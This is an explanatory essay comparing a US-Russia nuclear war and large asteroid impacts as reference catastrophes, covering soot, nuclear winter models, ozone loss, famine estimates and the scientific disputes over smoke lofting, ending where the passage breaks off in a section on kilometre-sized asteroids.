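# Nuclear war and large asteroid impacts as benchmarks for civilisational catastrophe

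## What a reference catastrophe is and how two disasters can be compared

A reference catastrophe, or benchmark, is a known disaster that people use to judge how severe or how probable another risk is. For risks to the survival of civilisation, the usual benchmarks are a large nuclear war and a large asteroid impact. These cover three quite different events: a war between the United States and Russia, the impact of an asteroid about one kilometre wide, and the impact of one about ten kilometres wide. An object of the larger size hit Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. Geologists call this the K–Pg impact, after the Cretaceous and Paleogene periods on either side of it.

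Calling a new technology "as dangerous as nuclear war" is most naturally a claim about severity. It means that if the technology goes wrong, the harm will be about as great as that of a nuclear war, whether the chance of that happening is one in ten or one in a billion. "Riskier than an asteroid" is more naturally read as a claim about probability. It usually also implies that people already live with the asteroid risk and could reasonably live with anything smaller.

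A benchmark disaster can set a standard for how bad an outcome is or for how likely is too likely, and a disaster that suits one purpose may be useless for the other. Nuclear war works reasonably well as a measure of severity. It doesn't work as a measure of acceptable likelihood, because there has never been a war between two large nuclear powers from which to estimate a frequency, and hardly anyone thinks the present chance of one is acceptable. The frequency of asteroid impacts can be estimated, because astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can count craters. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) gives the average time between impacts by asteroids of ten kilometres or more as about 100 million years, which makes the chance in any one year about one in 100 million. A technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance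 of killing everyone would be a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe in a given year as such an asteroid, though the outcome would be no worse.

Probability and severity can be combined into one number, expected deaths, by multiplying the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill. If a ten-kilometre asteroid would kill all eight billion people now alive and had a one in 100 million chance of hitting each year, the result would be 80 expected deaths a year. An industrial accident that would kill 8,000 people and has a one per cent chance of happening each year gives the same result. Expected deaths are useful for some purposes, but the figure alone doesn't distinguish a bad accident from human extinction.

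### Why the number of dead does not settle how bad a disaster is

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. A common threshold is 10% within five years, which today means about 800 million people. In a civilisational collapse, some people survive, but most of the world loses its states, industry and long-distance trade. Recovery means that the survivors' descendants rebuild an industrial civilisation. Extinction is the death of every human being.

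Only "global catastrophe" and "extinction" depend on a count of the dead. Collapse and recovery depend on what survivors can still do, and the death toll is not a reliable measure of that. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, but kingdoms, towns and long-distance trade survived. A disaster with a smaller toll might do more lasting damage if it wrecked power grids, ports and fertiliser plants everywhere at once. At the top of the scale, the count becomes misleading. An event that kills 99% of humanity leaves about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, who might recover. An event that kills everyone has a toll only about one per cent higher, but it rules out recovery.

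The phrase "as bad as nuclear war" is imprecise because people disagree about how bad nuclear war would be. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied both nuclear war and asteroid impacts, notes that estimates of the dead run "from none to Earth's population" in the abstract of a lecture at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many by ruining agriculture. Toon considers the blast deaths relatively easy to compute but the environmental deaths difficult to predict. With hundreds of millions dead, a nuclear war might barely cross the 10% threshold, but with ten times as many, collapse is a serious possibility. The difference comes almost entirely from the loss of sunlight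 and food after the explosions, which is also what makes a large asteroid dangerous to people on the far side of the planet.

### How particles in the upper atmosphere cause famine

Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere. Particles there last about a week, the climate scientist Alan Robock told the radio programme Science Friday. The stratosphere, which begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain, so fine particles that reach it can remain for months or years while winds carry them around the globe.

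In a nuclear war, the particles come mainly from burning cities. The heat of the fires lifts the smoke part of the way up. Sunlight then warms the black soot, which warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot with it. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* calls this "self-lofting". An asteroid impact pulverises and vaporises rock and throws the debris directly above the atmosphere, from where it falls back over the whole Earth. After the K–Pg impact, the returning debris probably also set forests alight, adding soot to the dust.

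From here on the two disasters follow the same course. The particles block sunlight, the ground cools, and rainfall weakens. Even if crops still get enough light to survive, the cold can make the growing season, the time between the last frost of spring and the first of autumn, too short for wheat or maize to ripen. Harvests then fail even in countries that no bomb or asteroid hit. People often call the cooling and darkness "nuclear winter" when a war causes them and "impact winter" when an asteroid does.

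Comparing the two disasters requires a common unit, and the choice of unit affects the comparison. A megaton (Mt) is the energy released by a million tonnes of TNT, about 4.2 × 10^15 joules; the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 Mt. Toon, Bardeen and Garcia (2016), in *Designing global climate and atmospheric chemistry simulations*, put the energy of the K–Pg impact at about 68 million Mt. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, considered a war with 4,400 explosions and a total yield of 440 Mt. Measured by energy, the asteroid impact was about 150,000 times larger than this war.

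The two disasters are much closer in soot than in explosive energy. Scientists measure a soot injection, the mass of black smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere, in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The 2008 estimate for the war was 180 Tg. The 2016 estimate for the K–Pg impact was 15,000 to 56,000 Tg, about 80 to 310 times as much, which is still an enormous difference but far smaller than the 150,000-fold difference in megatons. The gap is smaller because a warhead sets a city on fire, and most of the energy that lifts the smoke comes from the burning buildings and their contents, whereas much of an asteroid's energy goes into excavating and heating rock. Comparing the disasters by megatons alone therefore badly underrates the war.

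Even mass is only a stand-in for the thing that matters to plants, which is how much light gets through. For this the standard measure is optical depth, written τ (the Greek letter tau). Each unit of optical depth cuts a direct beam of light by a factor of e, about 2.72. At τ = 1, 37% of the beam gets through; at τ = 2, about 14%; at τ = 5, less than 1%. For a cloud of particles that all have the same size,

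τ = 3Mq / (4ρr)

Here M is the mass of particles above each square centimetre of ground, ρ (rho) is the density of the particle material, and r is the particle radius. The extinction efficiency, q, is the area of light that a particle removes from the beam divided by the particle's cross-section. It is roughly 2 for visible light and particles larger than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre).

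A spherical particle of radius r and density ρ has a mass of (4/3)πr³ρ, so if the column of air above a square centimetre holds a mass M of particles, it contains M/((4/3)πr³ρ) of them. Each particle blocks an area of qπr². Multiplying the number of particles by this area gives the formula, 3qM/(4rρ).

Because r is in the denominator, a given mass of material blocks far more light as fine powder than as coarse grit. Toon, Bardeen and Garcia estimate that the K–Pg impact spread about 0.44 grams of glassy spherules over each square centimetre of the Earth, and at most about 0.011 grams of soot, one-fortieth as much. The spherules were a quarter of a millimetre across, and the formula gives them an optical depth of about 20. If the soot clumped into particles one micrometre in radius, its optical depth was above 90. The spherules also fell out within a few days, while the much finer soot could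 stay aloft, so the soot had the greater long-term effect on the climate.

Optical depth is an imperfect common scale because it describes only the direct beam, and some of the light that particles scatter out of the beam still reaches the ground. Pale dust scatters much of the light and black soot mostly absorbs it, so two clouds with the same τ may not darken the ground equally. Alvarez and colleagues assumed that dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, in what is now Indonesia, had dimmed overhead sunlight by about 3%. A cloud with a thousand times as much dust would have an optical depth of about 30 and let through only one part in 10^13 of the sunlight. Allowing for some reflection by the dust, and for slightly less dust, raised this a millionfold to one part in 10^7, about a tenth of the light of a full moon. Their conclusion didn't change, since plants cannot grow at either light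 level, but for the thinner clouds of a nuclear war, a much smaller correction could determine whether there is a harvest.

### From the dinosaurs to nuclear winter

In 1975 a panel of the US National Research Council had already used Krakatoa as a benchmark for nuclear war. It judged that the dust from 10,000 Mt of nuclear explosions at ground level would probably cool the climate no more than that eruption had, though it noted a large uncertainty.

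A question about dinosaurs revived it. Alvarez and colleagues had found unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay that marks the end of the Cretaceous. The level was about 30 times the background in Italy and about 160 times in Denmark. They inferred that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, give or take 4, had hit the Earth. They proposed that its dust had darkened the sky for several years and stopped photosynthesis, starving plant-eating animals and then their predators.

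The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 report, describes how research on asteroid dust led to research on nuclear dust. In March 1981 William Moran noticed that dust from an asteroid impact would resemble dust from a large number of warheads, and he started discussions at the National Research Council. A panel met that December and again in April 1982. For the April meeting, Richard Turco, with Toon, James Pollack and Thomas Ackerman, prepared a first calculation of the climatic effect of nuclear dust, drawing on work that most of them were already doing on the asteroid. *Evolution of an impact-generated dust cloud and its effects on the atmosphere* (Toon, Pollack and colleagues, 1982) presented the asteroid work and corrected the Alvarez account of how long the dust stays up. Large quantities remain in the atmosphere for only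 three to six months, because the particles collide, stick together and sink.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks, in a study for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, had just worked out that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block a great deal of sunlight, and the panel heard about this at the same April meeting. Turco's group studied smoke and dust together in *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, 1983), which specialists call TTAPS after the authors' initials. They used models first developed for volcanic eruptions, and found that about 100 Mt on major city centres might be enough to produce smoke with an optical depth above 2 for weeks. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter", as Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* reported at the time.

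Nuclear war research later supplied models for asteroid studies too. *Acute effects of a large bolide impact simulated by a global atmospheric circulation model* describes a plan to take a three-dimensional model built for studies of nuclear war and run it for a two-kilometre asteroid. Some researchers also worked on both subjects. Charles Bardeen calculated the casualties and soot for the 2008 article on nuclear war, which also thanks Rolando Garcia, and both were Toon's co-authors on the 2016 asteroid paper. Toon and Robock's book *Earth in Flames* (2025) is about the parallel between the two disasters, covering how an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and how humans might avoid a similar fate.

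The parallel is sound for the mechanism but weaker for size. According to the publisher's description of Toon and Robock's book, a few hundred weapons on crowded cities could bring "the same types of conditions" that the dinosaurs experienced. "Types" refers to the kind of conditions, not their severity. On Toon's published figures, the asteroid put up at least 80 times as much soot as a war with several thousand weapons would, and the Stanford abstract accordingly calls the ancient disaster "physically similar, but more extreme".

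Specialists on asteroids and specialists on nuclear war overlap heavily as groups, so if both conclude that soot in the stratosphere would ruin harvests, their agreement should not be counted as two independent confirmations. The nuclear research is also disputed. In *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022), the historian Spencer Weart recalls that the 1983 team announced its results with the explicit aim of promoting arms control, that most of its critics opposed disarmament, and that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider and a co-author soon argued for a milder "nuclear fall". In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), Scouras, Ice and Proper reviewed the studies up to 2020 and still judged the science unresolved. Most of the recent research groups had found global effects even from a war between India and Pakistan, but one at Los Alamos National Laboratory had found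 negligible ones.

The overlap is only partial, though. Researchers can check a model of the K–Pg impact against the soot and iridium it left in the rocks and the record of which species vanished. They have no such evidence for nuclear winter, and must estimate in turn which targets the weapons would hit, how much there would burn, how much smoke would result and how high it would climb. Scouras and colleagues find that studies differ greatly in how they make these estimates.

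Errors in the shared models affect some comparisons more than others. If the models keep soot in the stratosphere for too long, they exaggerate the effects of both nuclear war and an asteroid impact, so the ratio between the two may still be roughly right. But when someone compares a new technology with either disaster, the error affects only one side and distorts the comparison.

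## A nuclear war between the United States and Russia

Most studies of how a war between the United States and Russia would affect the climate start from a scenario that Toon, Robock and Turco described in 2008. It has 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each (a kiloton is a thousand tonnes of TNT), nearly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 2002 treaty allowed the two countries to deploy that many long-range warheads between them, but the number now looks high. New START, which replaced that treaty and ran until February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress. A war of 4,400 explosions would therefore need warheads from storage. The scenario's yield per weapon is lower than the average in the two strategic arsenals, which Bardeen, Kinnison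 and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, put at about 6,000 weapons and 1,500 megatons, or 250 kilotons per weapon.

### Blast, fire and fallout

A missile launched from one country reaches the other in about half an hour. When a 100-kiloton weapon explodes high above a city, the blast brings down most houses within about three kilometres. The flash of heat causes severe burns and ignites dry material about a kilometre farther out. The blast wave arrives after the flash and can blow out some of the fires, but it also leaves smouldering rubble that may flare up again.

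In a study mainly about famine, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that this war would directly kill 360 million people, or about 82,000 per weapon. The scenario also includes attacks on China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which is why the toll can be so high when the United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million people. In the study's smallest war between India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons kill 27 million people, or 270,000 per weapon. Deaths per weapon are higher there partly because South Asian cities are more crowded, and partly because a country with thousands of weapons runs out of large cities to aim at. Halving the number of weapons in a war between the United States and Russia would probably cut the direct deaths by much less than half if the attackers still aimed at the biggest cities first.

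Fallout would add to this toll. A fireball that touches the ground sucks up soil and debris, which fall back as highly radioactive dust, mostly downwind and within 24 hours. A bomb that explodes high in the air produces far less of it. Attackers would use ground bursts mainly against buried targets such as missile silos, and air bursts against cities, so a war that targeted weapons would produce more fallout and less smoke than one that targeted cities.

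The radiation fades quickly. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. People who can stay in a basement for the first few days avoid most of the dose. Fine particles travel much further. Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues simulated a smaller war on the border of Ukraine and Russia, in which about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material came down in the Southern Hemisphere, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. This material would be far less dangerous than the dust just downwind of a silo because it would be spread over half the planet. The number of people fallout would kill depends heavily on targets, wind and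 shelter. Congress left the subject out of the National Academies' review.

### Smoke, darkness and cold

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) presents the main climate simulation of the 4,400-weapon war. The simulation starts with 150 Tg of soot, rounded down from the 2008 estimate of 180 Tg to allow for heavier losses to rain. The soot enters the atmosphere over the two countries during one week in May, at altitudes of roughly 9 to 13 kilometres. The paper compares results from two climate models.

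Robock and two colleagues ran the older climate model, ModelE, in 2007. It divides the atmosphere into 23 layers up to a height of 80 kilometres and gives every soot particle a fixed radius of 0.1 micrometres. The newer model, WACCM4, has 66 layers up to 140 kilometres and allows particles to collide and stick together in loose, branching clumps. In WACCM4, the smoke covers much of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and reaches the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks. Sunlight heats the smoke so strongly that some of it rises to about 80 kilometres.

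Spread evenly over the Earth, 150 Tg of soot would put 0.29 grams above each square metre. The cloud's optical depth is this mass multiplied by the area each gram blocks (3q/4ρr in the formula for optical depth). A gram blocks about 9.6 square metres in WACCM4 and 5.5 in ModelE, so the optical depth is about 2.8 in WACCM4, which would let 6% of a direct beam through, and 1.6 in ModelE, which would let 20% through. Scattered light also reaches the ground, and some of the soot falls out early, so in both models the surface receives 30–40% of its normal sunlight during the first six months. In WACCM4, sunlight stays below 40% of normal for three years and takes about ten years to return to normal.

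Global average temperature falls by more than 8°C in both models. In WACCM4, it is 9.5°C below normal a year after the war. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was about 5°C colder than today.

The soot takes 3.5 years to decline to 37% of its starting mass in WACCM4 and 4.6 years in ModelE. After ten years, less than 2 Tg remains in WACCM4 and 19 Tg in ModelE. The winter is still 1 to 2 K colder in WACCM4 from the second year to the fifth, because its clumped particles absorb about twice as much sunlight per gram and grow heavy enough to fall quickly only after the second year. WACCM4 then recovers faster, but chilled oceans and expanded sea ice still hold global temperature 0.5 to 1 K below normal for up to 15 years after the war.

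Farmland cools more than the averages suggest, because land cools much more than sea. For up to three summers, the interiors of North America and Eurasia are 20 K or more below normal. In the second summer, the average temperature is below freezing as far south as northern Texas, Arkansas and Missouri. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rises above freezing only once in two years. Ukraine is a little milder, with minimum temperatures close to freezing in the second summer and spells of several days below it.

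The growing season shrinks to under 50 days across much of the interior United States and most of Eastern Europe, and to under 25 days everywhere in Russia. In China, only the southeast stays above freezing through the summer. Farther south, the problem is too little rain. Global rainfall drops by as much as 58% in WACCM4 and 47% in ModelE, and in WACCM4 the Asian summer monsoon does not return for at least seven years.

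The close agreement between the two models is good evidence about what 150 Tg of soot would do, but not about whether a war would produce that much, since the researchers put that amount into both models. Coupe and colleagues call the scenario "a near worst case".

### Ozone loss

Soot also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In WACCM4, the part of the stratosphere that holds most of the ozone warms by more than 100 K for about three years. The heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone and lets more water vapour into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits it into fragments that also destroy ozone.

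In the 1980s most researchers attributed ozone loss after a nuclear war to the nitrogen oxides that form in nuclear fireballs. Only weapons of more than about 800 kilotons have fireballs strong enough to carry these gases directly into the stratosphere, and the United States and Russia have retired most of their very large warheads. Bardeen and colleagues found that nitrogen oxides would add only about 5% to the ozone loss in the first few years. With 150 Tg of soot, global ozone would fall by 75% at the worst point and take 15 years to recover.

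At first the soot also shields the ground from ultraviolet light. After about three years, when the smoke has thinned but the ozone has not recovered, the UV Index in the tropics rises above 35 and stays there for four years. The World Health Organization classes 11 as extreme. The worst ultraviolet exposure comes as the cold begins to ease and farmers might hope to plant again.

Ozone loss is not proportional to the size of a nuclear war. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 5 Tg of soot and found a global ozone loss of about 12%. A simulated war between the United States and Russia, with 16 Tg of soot, caused about the same loss. Zhuo told Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, that air rises more strongly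 in the tropics and carries the smoke higher, where it stays longer and spreads more widely. Ultraviolet light increased by up to 30% even in the tropics.

The simulations all show ozone loss, but its size is less certain. For the same 5 Tg of smoke, Bardeen and colleagues found a 25% loss, about twice Zhuo's figure. Simulations that also include chlorine and bromine from the burning cities, which react on the surface of the smoke particles, give a loss nearer 40%.

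### From failed harvests to famine

Xia and colleagues used climate simulations to drive models of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and of ocean fisheries. They considered six amounts of soot, five for wars between India and Pakistan and one for the 4,400-weapon war. With 5 Tg of soot, the calories from these crops fall by 7% on average over the first five years, a bigger shock than any since records began in 1961. With 150 Tg, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish can't make up the loss, because the wild catch provides only a tiny part of the world's calories.

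Estimating deaths from a harvest requires assumptions about what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food would then stop. For the headline death tolls, they also assumed that people would eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals and use the other half to keep some livestock. Each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, enough to keep them alive and working, and give everyone else nothing. The last column below shows how many people would be getting nothing by the end of the second year, out of a world population of 6.7 billion in 2010. The change in food supply is also measured against 2010.

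| Soot | Weapons | Direct deaths | World food supply in second year | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
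| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

These figures are the source of the often-repeated claim that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. The two India-Pakistan scenarios with more than two billion deaths assume 250 and 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each. But outside analysts estimated that the two countries had about 350 warheads between them in 2025, most of them thought to be much less powerful.

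The assumption about trade matters even more. In the 5 Tg war, the world has more food for people than it had in 2010, because so much animal feed goes to people, yet 255 million starve because they live in countries that import food. Xia and colleagues also calculated that if trade stopped and harvests stayed normal, about 5% of the world's people, some 350 million, could not be fed from their own countries' harvests. In the 47 Tg war, there would be just enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that war therefore depends on political choices as much as on climate.

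In the largest war, the cold itself would cause most of the harm, and sharing food would not save most people. Average food intake in 2010 was about 2,310 calories a day, and a 77% cut would leave about 530. Even if that food were shared perfectly, it would feed only 28% of humanity at 1,911 calories each, compared with 20% without trade. Eating all the food that households now waste would raise the 28% to about 35%.

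Xia and colleagues left out some factors that would lower the death toll. They did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops or moving their fields, or for people producing food without sunlight, and they did not subtract people killed by the bombs from the number who need food. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, extra ultraviolet light and frosts that kill crops outright, all of which would raise the toll. It is hard to say which set of omissions has the larger effect, though in the 150 Tg war the second set could hardly make things worse in Russia, China or the United States, where food supplies are already down by 99%.

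### The dispute over soot

All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Researchers have debated this mostly for a small war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Toon, Robock, Bardeen and their colleagues at the University of Colorado, Rutgers University and the National Center for Atmospheric Research disagree with a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), Hess traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a nuclear explosion over a city.

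Researchers disagree much less about how soot high in the atmosphere would affect the climate than about how much would get there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), the Los Alamos team first put 5 Tg of soot directly into the upper troposphere, at 9 to 13 kilometres, as earlier studies had done, and found similar effects on temperature and rainfall. When the team then simulated the fires themselves, they produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than before, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of these simulations produced a nuclear winter.

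#### How much there is to burn

The amounts of soot, 3.7 and 5 Tg, are similar but come from very different fires. Toon's group estimates about 11 tonnes of burnable material for each person in the burned area and assumes that 2% of it becomes soot. Fires covering the homes of 23 million people would therefore burn 250 million tonnes of fuel and produce 5 million tonnes of soot. The Los Alamos team assumed that all the burned fuel became soot, which it describes as an upper bound, so its fires need to burn only a few million tonnes of fuel to produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot. This assumption maximises the soot from each tonne of fuel, but burning fuel also supplies the heat that lifts the smoke, so a fire with a small fraction of the fuel lifts its smoke much less strongly.

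Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb rather than a dense city. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main US weapons laboratory, tested how much this matters by simulating the same war with different amounts of fuel. With 1 gram burned per square centimetre of ground, the soot stayed low and rain soon removed it, with no effect on the average global climate. With 16 grams, and 100 fires like the great urban firestorms of the past burning at once, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, by 1 to 1.5 °C according to ZME Science. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

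For comparison, 250 million tonnes of fuel spread over 100 burned areas the size of Hiroshima's, about 13 square kilometres each, comes to 19 grams per square centimetre. So Toon's group assumes fuel loads like those in Livermore's high case, while the 2018 Los Alamos study assumes one much closer to Livermore's low case. Surveyors could settle which is more accurate for a given city by counting what is in its buildings, but nobody has yet done this for most of the likely targets.

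#### Whether a firestorm forms

A firestorm is a fire so intense that it makes its own wind, drawing air in from all sides and sending it up in a single column. It lifts smoke far higher than separate fires do. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki, where hills broke up the city, did not. The usual rule is that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and no more than a light wind.

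Robock and his co-authors argued that the Los Alamos team had used too strong a wind and had not produced a firestorm. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner and colleagues, 2019), the team agreed that it had not produced a firestorm, but said that its wind of 2.4 metres per second was below the upper limit for one. It also argued that firestorms are unlikely in the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities because the buildings there are mostly concrete. This is reasonable as far as the structures are concerned, but concrete buildings still contain furniture, plastics and fuel. According to the National Academies, how such material burns after a blast has buried it under rubble is poorly understood.

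#### How high the smoke goes

In one of the Los Alamos cases, about 0.2 Tg of 3.2 Tg of soot, or 6%, reached the stratosphere. The team responded to critics with new runs at higher fuel loads, up to about 73 grams per square centimetre. These produced much more soot, but the share reaching the stratosphere was still about 6%. This weakens the objection that the first result came only from a shortage of fuel.

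There are two other objections to the Los Alamos simulations. First, they covered only 40 minutes, whereas a burning city may burn for hours. Reisner and colleagues reply that most of the soot capable of reaching the upper atmosphere rises early. Second, the simulations left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume, which drives ordinary thunderstorms up to the edge of the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues agree that this needs more research. In the Livermore team's simulations, a sufficiently intense fire did put soot into the stratosphere, so the Los Alamos figure of 6% is hard to accept as a general rule.

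Wildfires provide some evidence from outside the models. Coupe and colleagues recount that in August 2017 a forest fire in British Columbia put a few tenths of a teragram of smoke into the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres. Sunlight warmed the smoke, and within a few weeks it had risen above 20 kilometres. This confirms the self-lofting on which nuclear winter depends, but it doesn't show how much smoke from a burning city would reach the height where self-lofting takes over.

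#### How much rains out

Water condensing in a plume lifts it, but also forms rain that washes out soot. Toon's group assumed in 2007 that rain would remove 20% of the soot before it could rise. In a later simulation with an earlier version of the model Coupe used, rain removed 28%, while the 2007 ModelE run was set up so that rain removed none during the first day. Fresh soot repels water and is hard to wash out, but a coating of organic compounds from the same fire can make it easier to remove. Most of these simulations leave out this effect because they treat the smoke as pure black carbon. If rain in the plumes removed 80% of the soot, a war modelled at 150 Tg would produce roughly 40 Tg instead.

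Each side has become suspicious of the other because some of the doubters work for weapons laboratories, and Coupe and colleagues end their article with a call for disarmament. Yet Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that fires in dense cities could cool the planet. The arguments about South Asia also don't apply directly to a larger war. A 100-kiloton weapon sets fire to a much bigger area at once than a 15-kiloton weapon, which favours firestorms. But India and Pakistan are usually assumed to target city centres, while many American and Russian warheads would be aimed at silos, airfields and submarine bases with little around them to burn. Bardeen and colleagues used the 150 Tg figure themselves, but think it is probably too high for a war against military targets in only the two countries.

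### Where the uncertainty is greatest

The National Academies' review, published in June 2025, follows the chain of causes from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Its committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It judged climate simulation relatively robust and found the largest uncertainties near the start of the chain, in the choice of targets and the behaviour of the fires, and near the end, in ecosystems and human society. Errors also accumulate along the chain, so estimates of famine are more uncertain than the estimates of smoke they depend on.

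The committee proposed a large war of 2,000 warheads as a baseline for future studies, assuming that a country would use about half of its stockpile and hold the rest back. If soot were proportional to the number of weapons, the estimate would fall from 150 Tg to about 70 Tg. The committee also asked several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that, when the review appeared, committee members urged researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible ones.

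In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated a war that released only 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and fell out within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg increased the amount that rose above that height by a factor of 2.6, because a thicker cloud heats itself more and so rises further. With 12 Tg, the planet was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first summer, before the longer cooling set in. Six to fifteen years after the war, it was 0.2 °C cooler than normal with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C cooler with 24 Tg.

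Their model has a coarse stratosphere and became unstable above about 40 Tg of soot, so other models may not reproduce the early warming. Other simulations show more cooling from less soot. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, which gives the Exeter group's climate results, reports that 5 Tg cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in the first year. Coupe and colleagues found that models agree at 150 Tg, where the shock is large enough to outweigh most differences between them, but evidently the same agreement cannot be assumed for smaller amounts.

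The United Nations Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which the General Assembly created in 2024, is due to publish a broader assessment in 2027. In November, Pugwash, an international association of scientists concerned with disarmament, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a set of papers from a workshop in Stockholm. Pugwash meant the papers to help such findings reach governments, especially in the Nordic countries.

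### A range of outcomes

At the low end, the smoke stays low in the atmosphere or the attackers mostly spare cities, and people die from the explosions, the fallout and the breakdown of trade and services. Even if all 4,400 weapons were aimed as in the 2008 scenario, the 360 million direct deaths would be about 4.5% of today's population, less than half the 10% that marks a global catastrophe. A halt to the food trade could by itself put a similar number of people at risk, so the war might still exceed that threshold without a nuclear winter.

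Wars that put 10 to 30 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere are in the middle of the range. Applying the Los Alamos share of 6% to the 2008 estimate of 180 Tg gives about 11 Tg, although the larger weapons make that a rough guide at best. For 16 and 27 Tg, Xia and colleagues estimated that 0.9 and 1.4 billion people would be without food, or 14% and 21% of the population in their study. Most of them would survive if countries kept sharing food. The simulations placed the smoke over South Asia, where it rises higher, so the same mass from Russia and the United States might do less harm.

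If cities are the targets and the smoke behaves as Toon's group expects, the 2,000-warhead war falls between the 47 and 150 Tg cases and could leave between 2.5 and 5.3 billion people without food. At 150 Tg, four in five people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. "As bad as a nuclear war between the United States and Russia" can therefore mean the death of one person in twenty or of four in five. Most of the difference depends on which targets are hit, how much smoke rises too high for rain to wash it out, and whether countries with spare food still sell it.

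## An asteroid about one kilometre wide

Since the early 1990s, planetary scientists have generally treated an asteroid one to two kilometres wide as the smallest that could threaten civilisation. The figure comes from an estimate of how much dust would ruin harvests around the world, and that estimate drew heavily on research on nuclear winter.

### How scientists chose the threshold

By a widely used criterion that the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in 1994, an impact is globally catastrophic if it would destroy food crops and kill more than a quarter of the world's people, or about two billion today. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) derives the threshold from the cooling needed to cause deaths on that scale. If the surface cooled by a few degrees for many months, crop yields would fall enough to cause mass starvation, because few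 countries store a year's worth of food. The threshold is therefore the energy at which an impact throws enough fine dust into the stratosphere to cause that much cooling.

Toon and his co-authors calculated that a 100,000 Mt impact on land would produce a dust cloud with an optical depth near 1. The effects would resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, with crop losses in at least some regions. At 1 million Mt, the optical depth would be about 10, less than 1% of sunlight would get through, and crops would fail across the world. Morrison and colleagues put the threshold between these, at 500,000 Mt, which corresponds to an asteroid nearly two kilometres wide. They thought the true energy might be ten times higher or lower. Because energy grows with the cube of the diameter, that range corresponds to asteroids from just under one kilometre to just under four kilometres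 wide.

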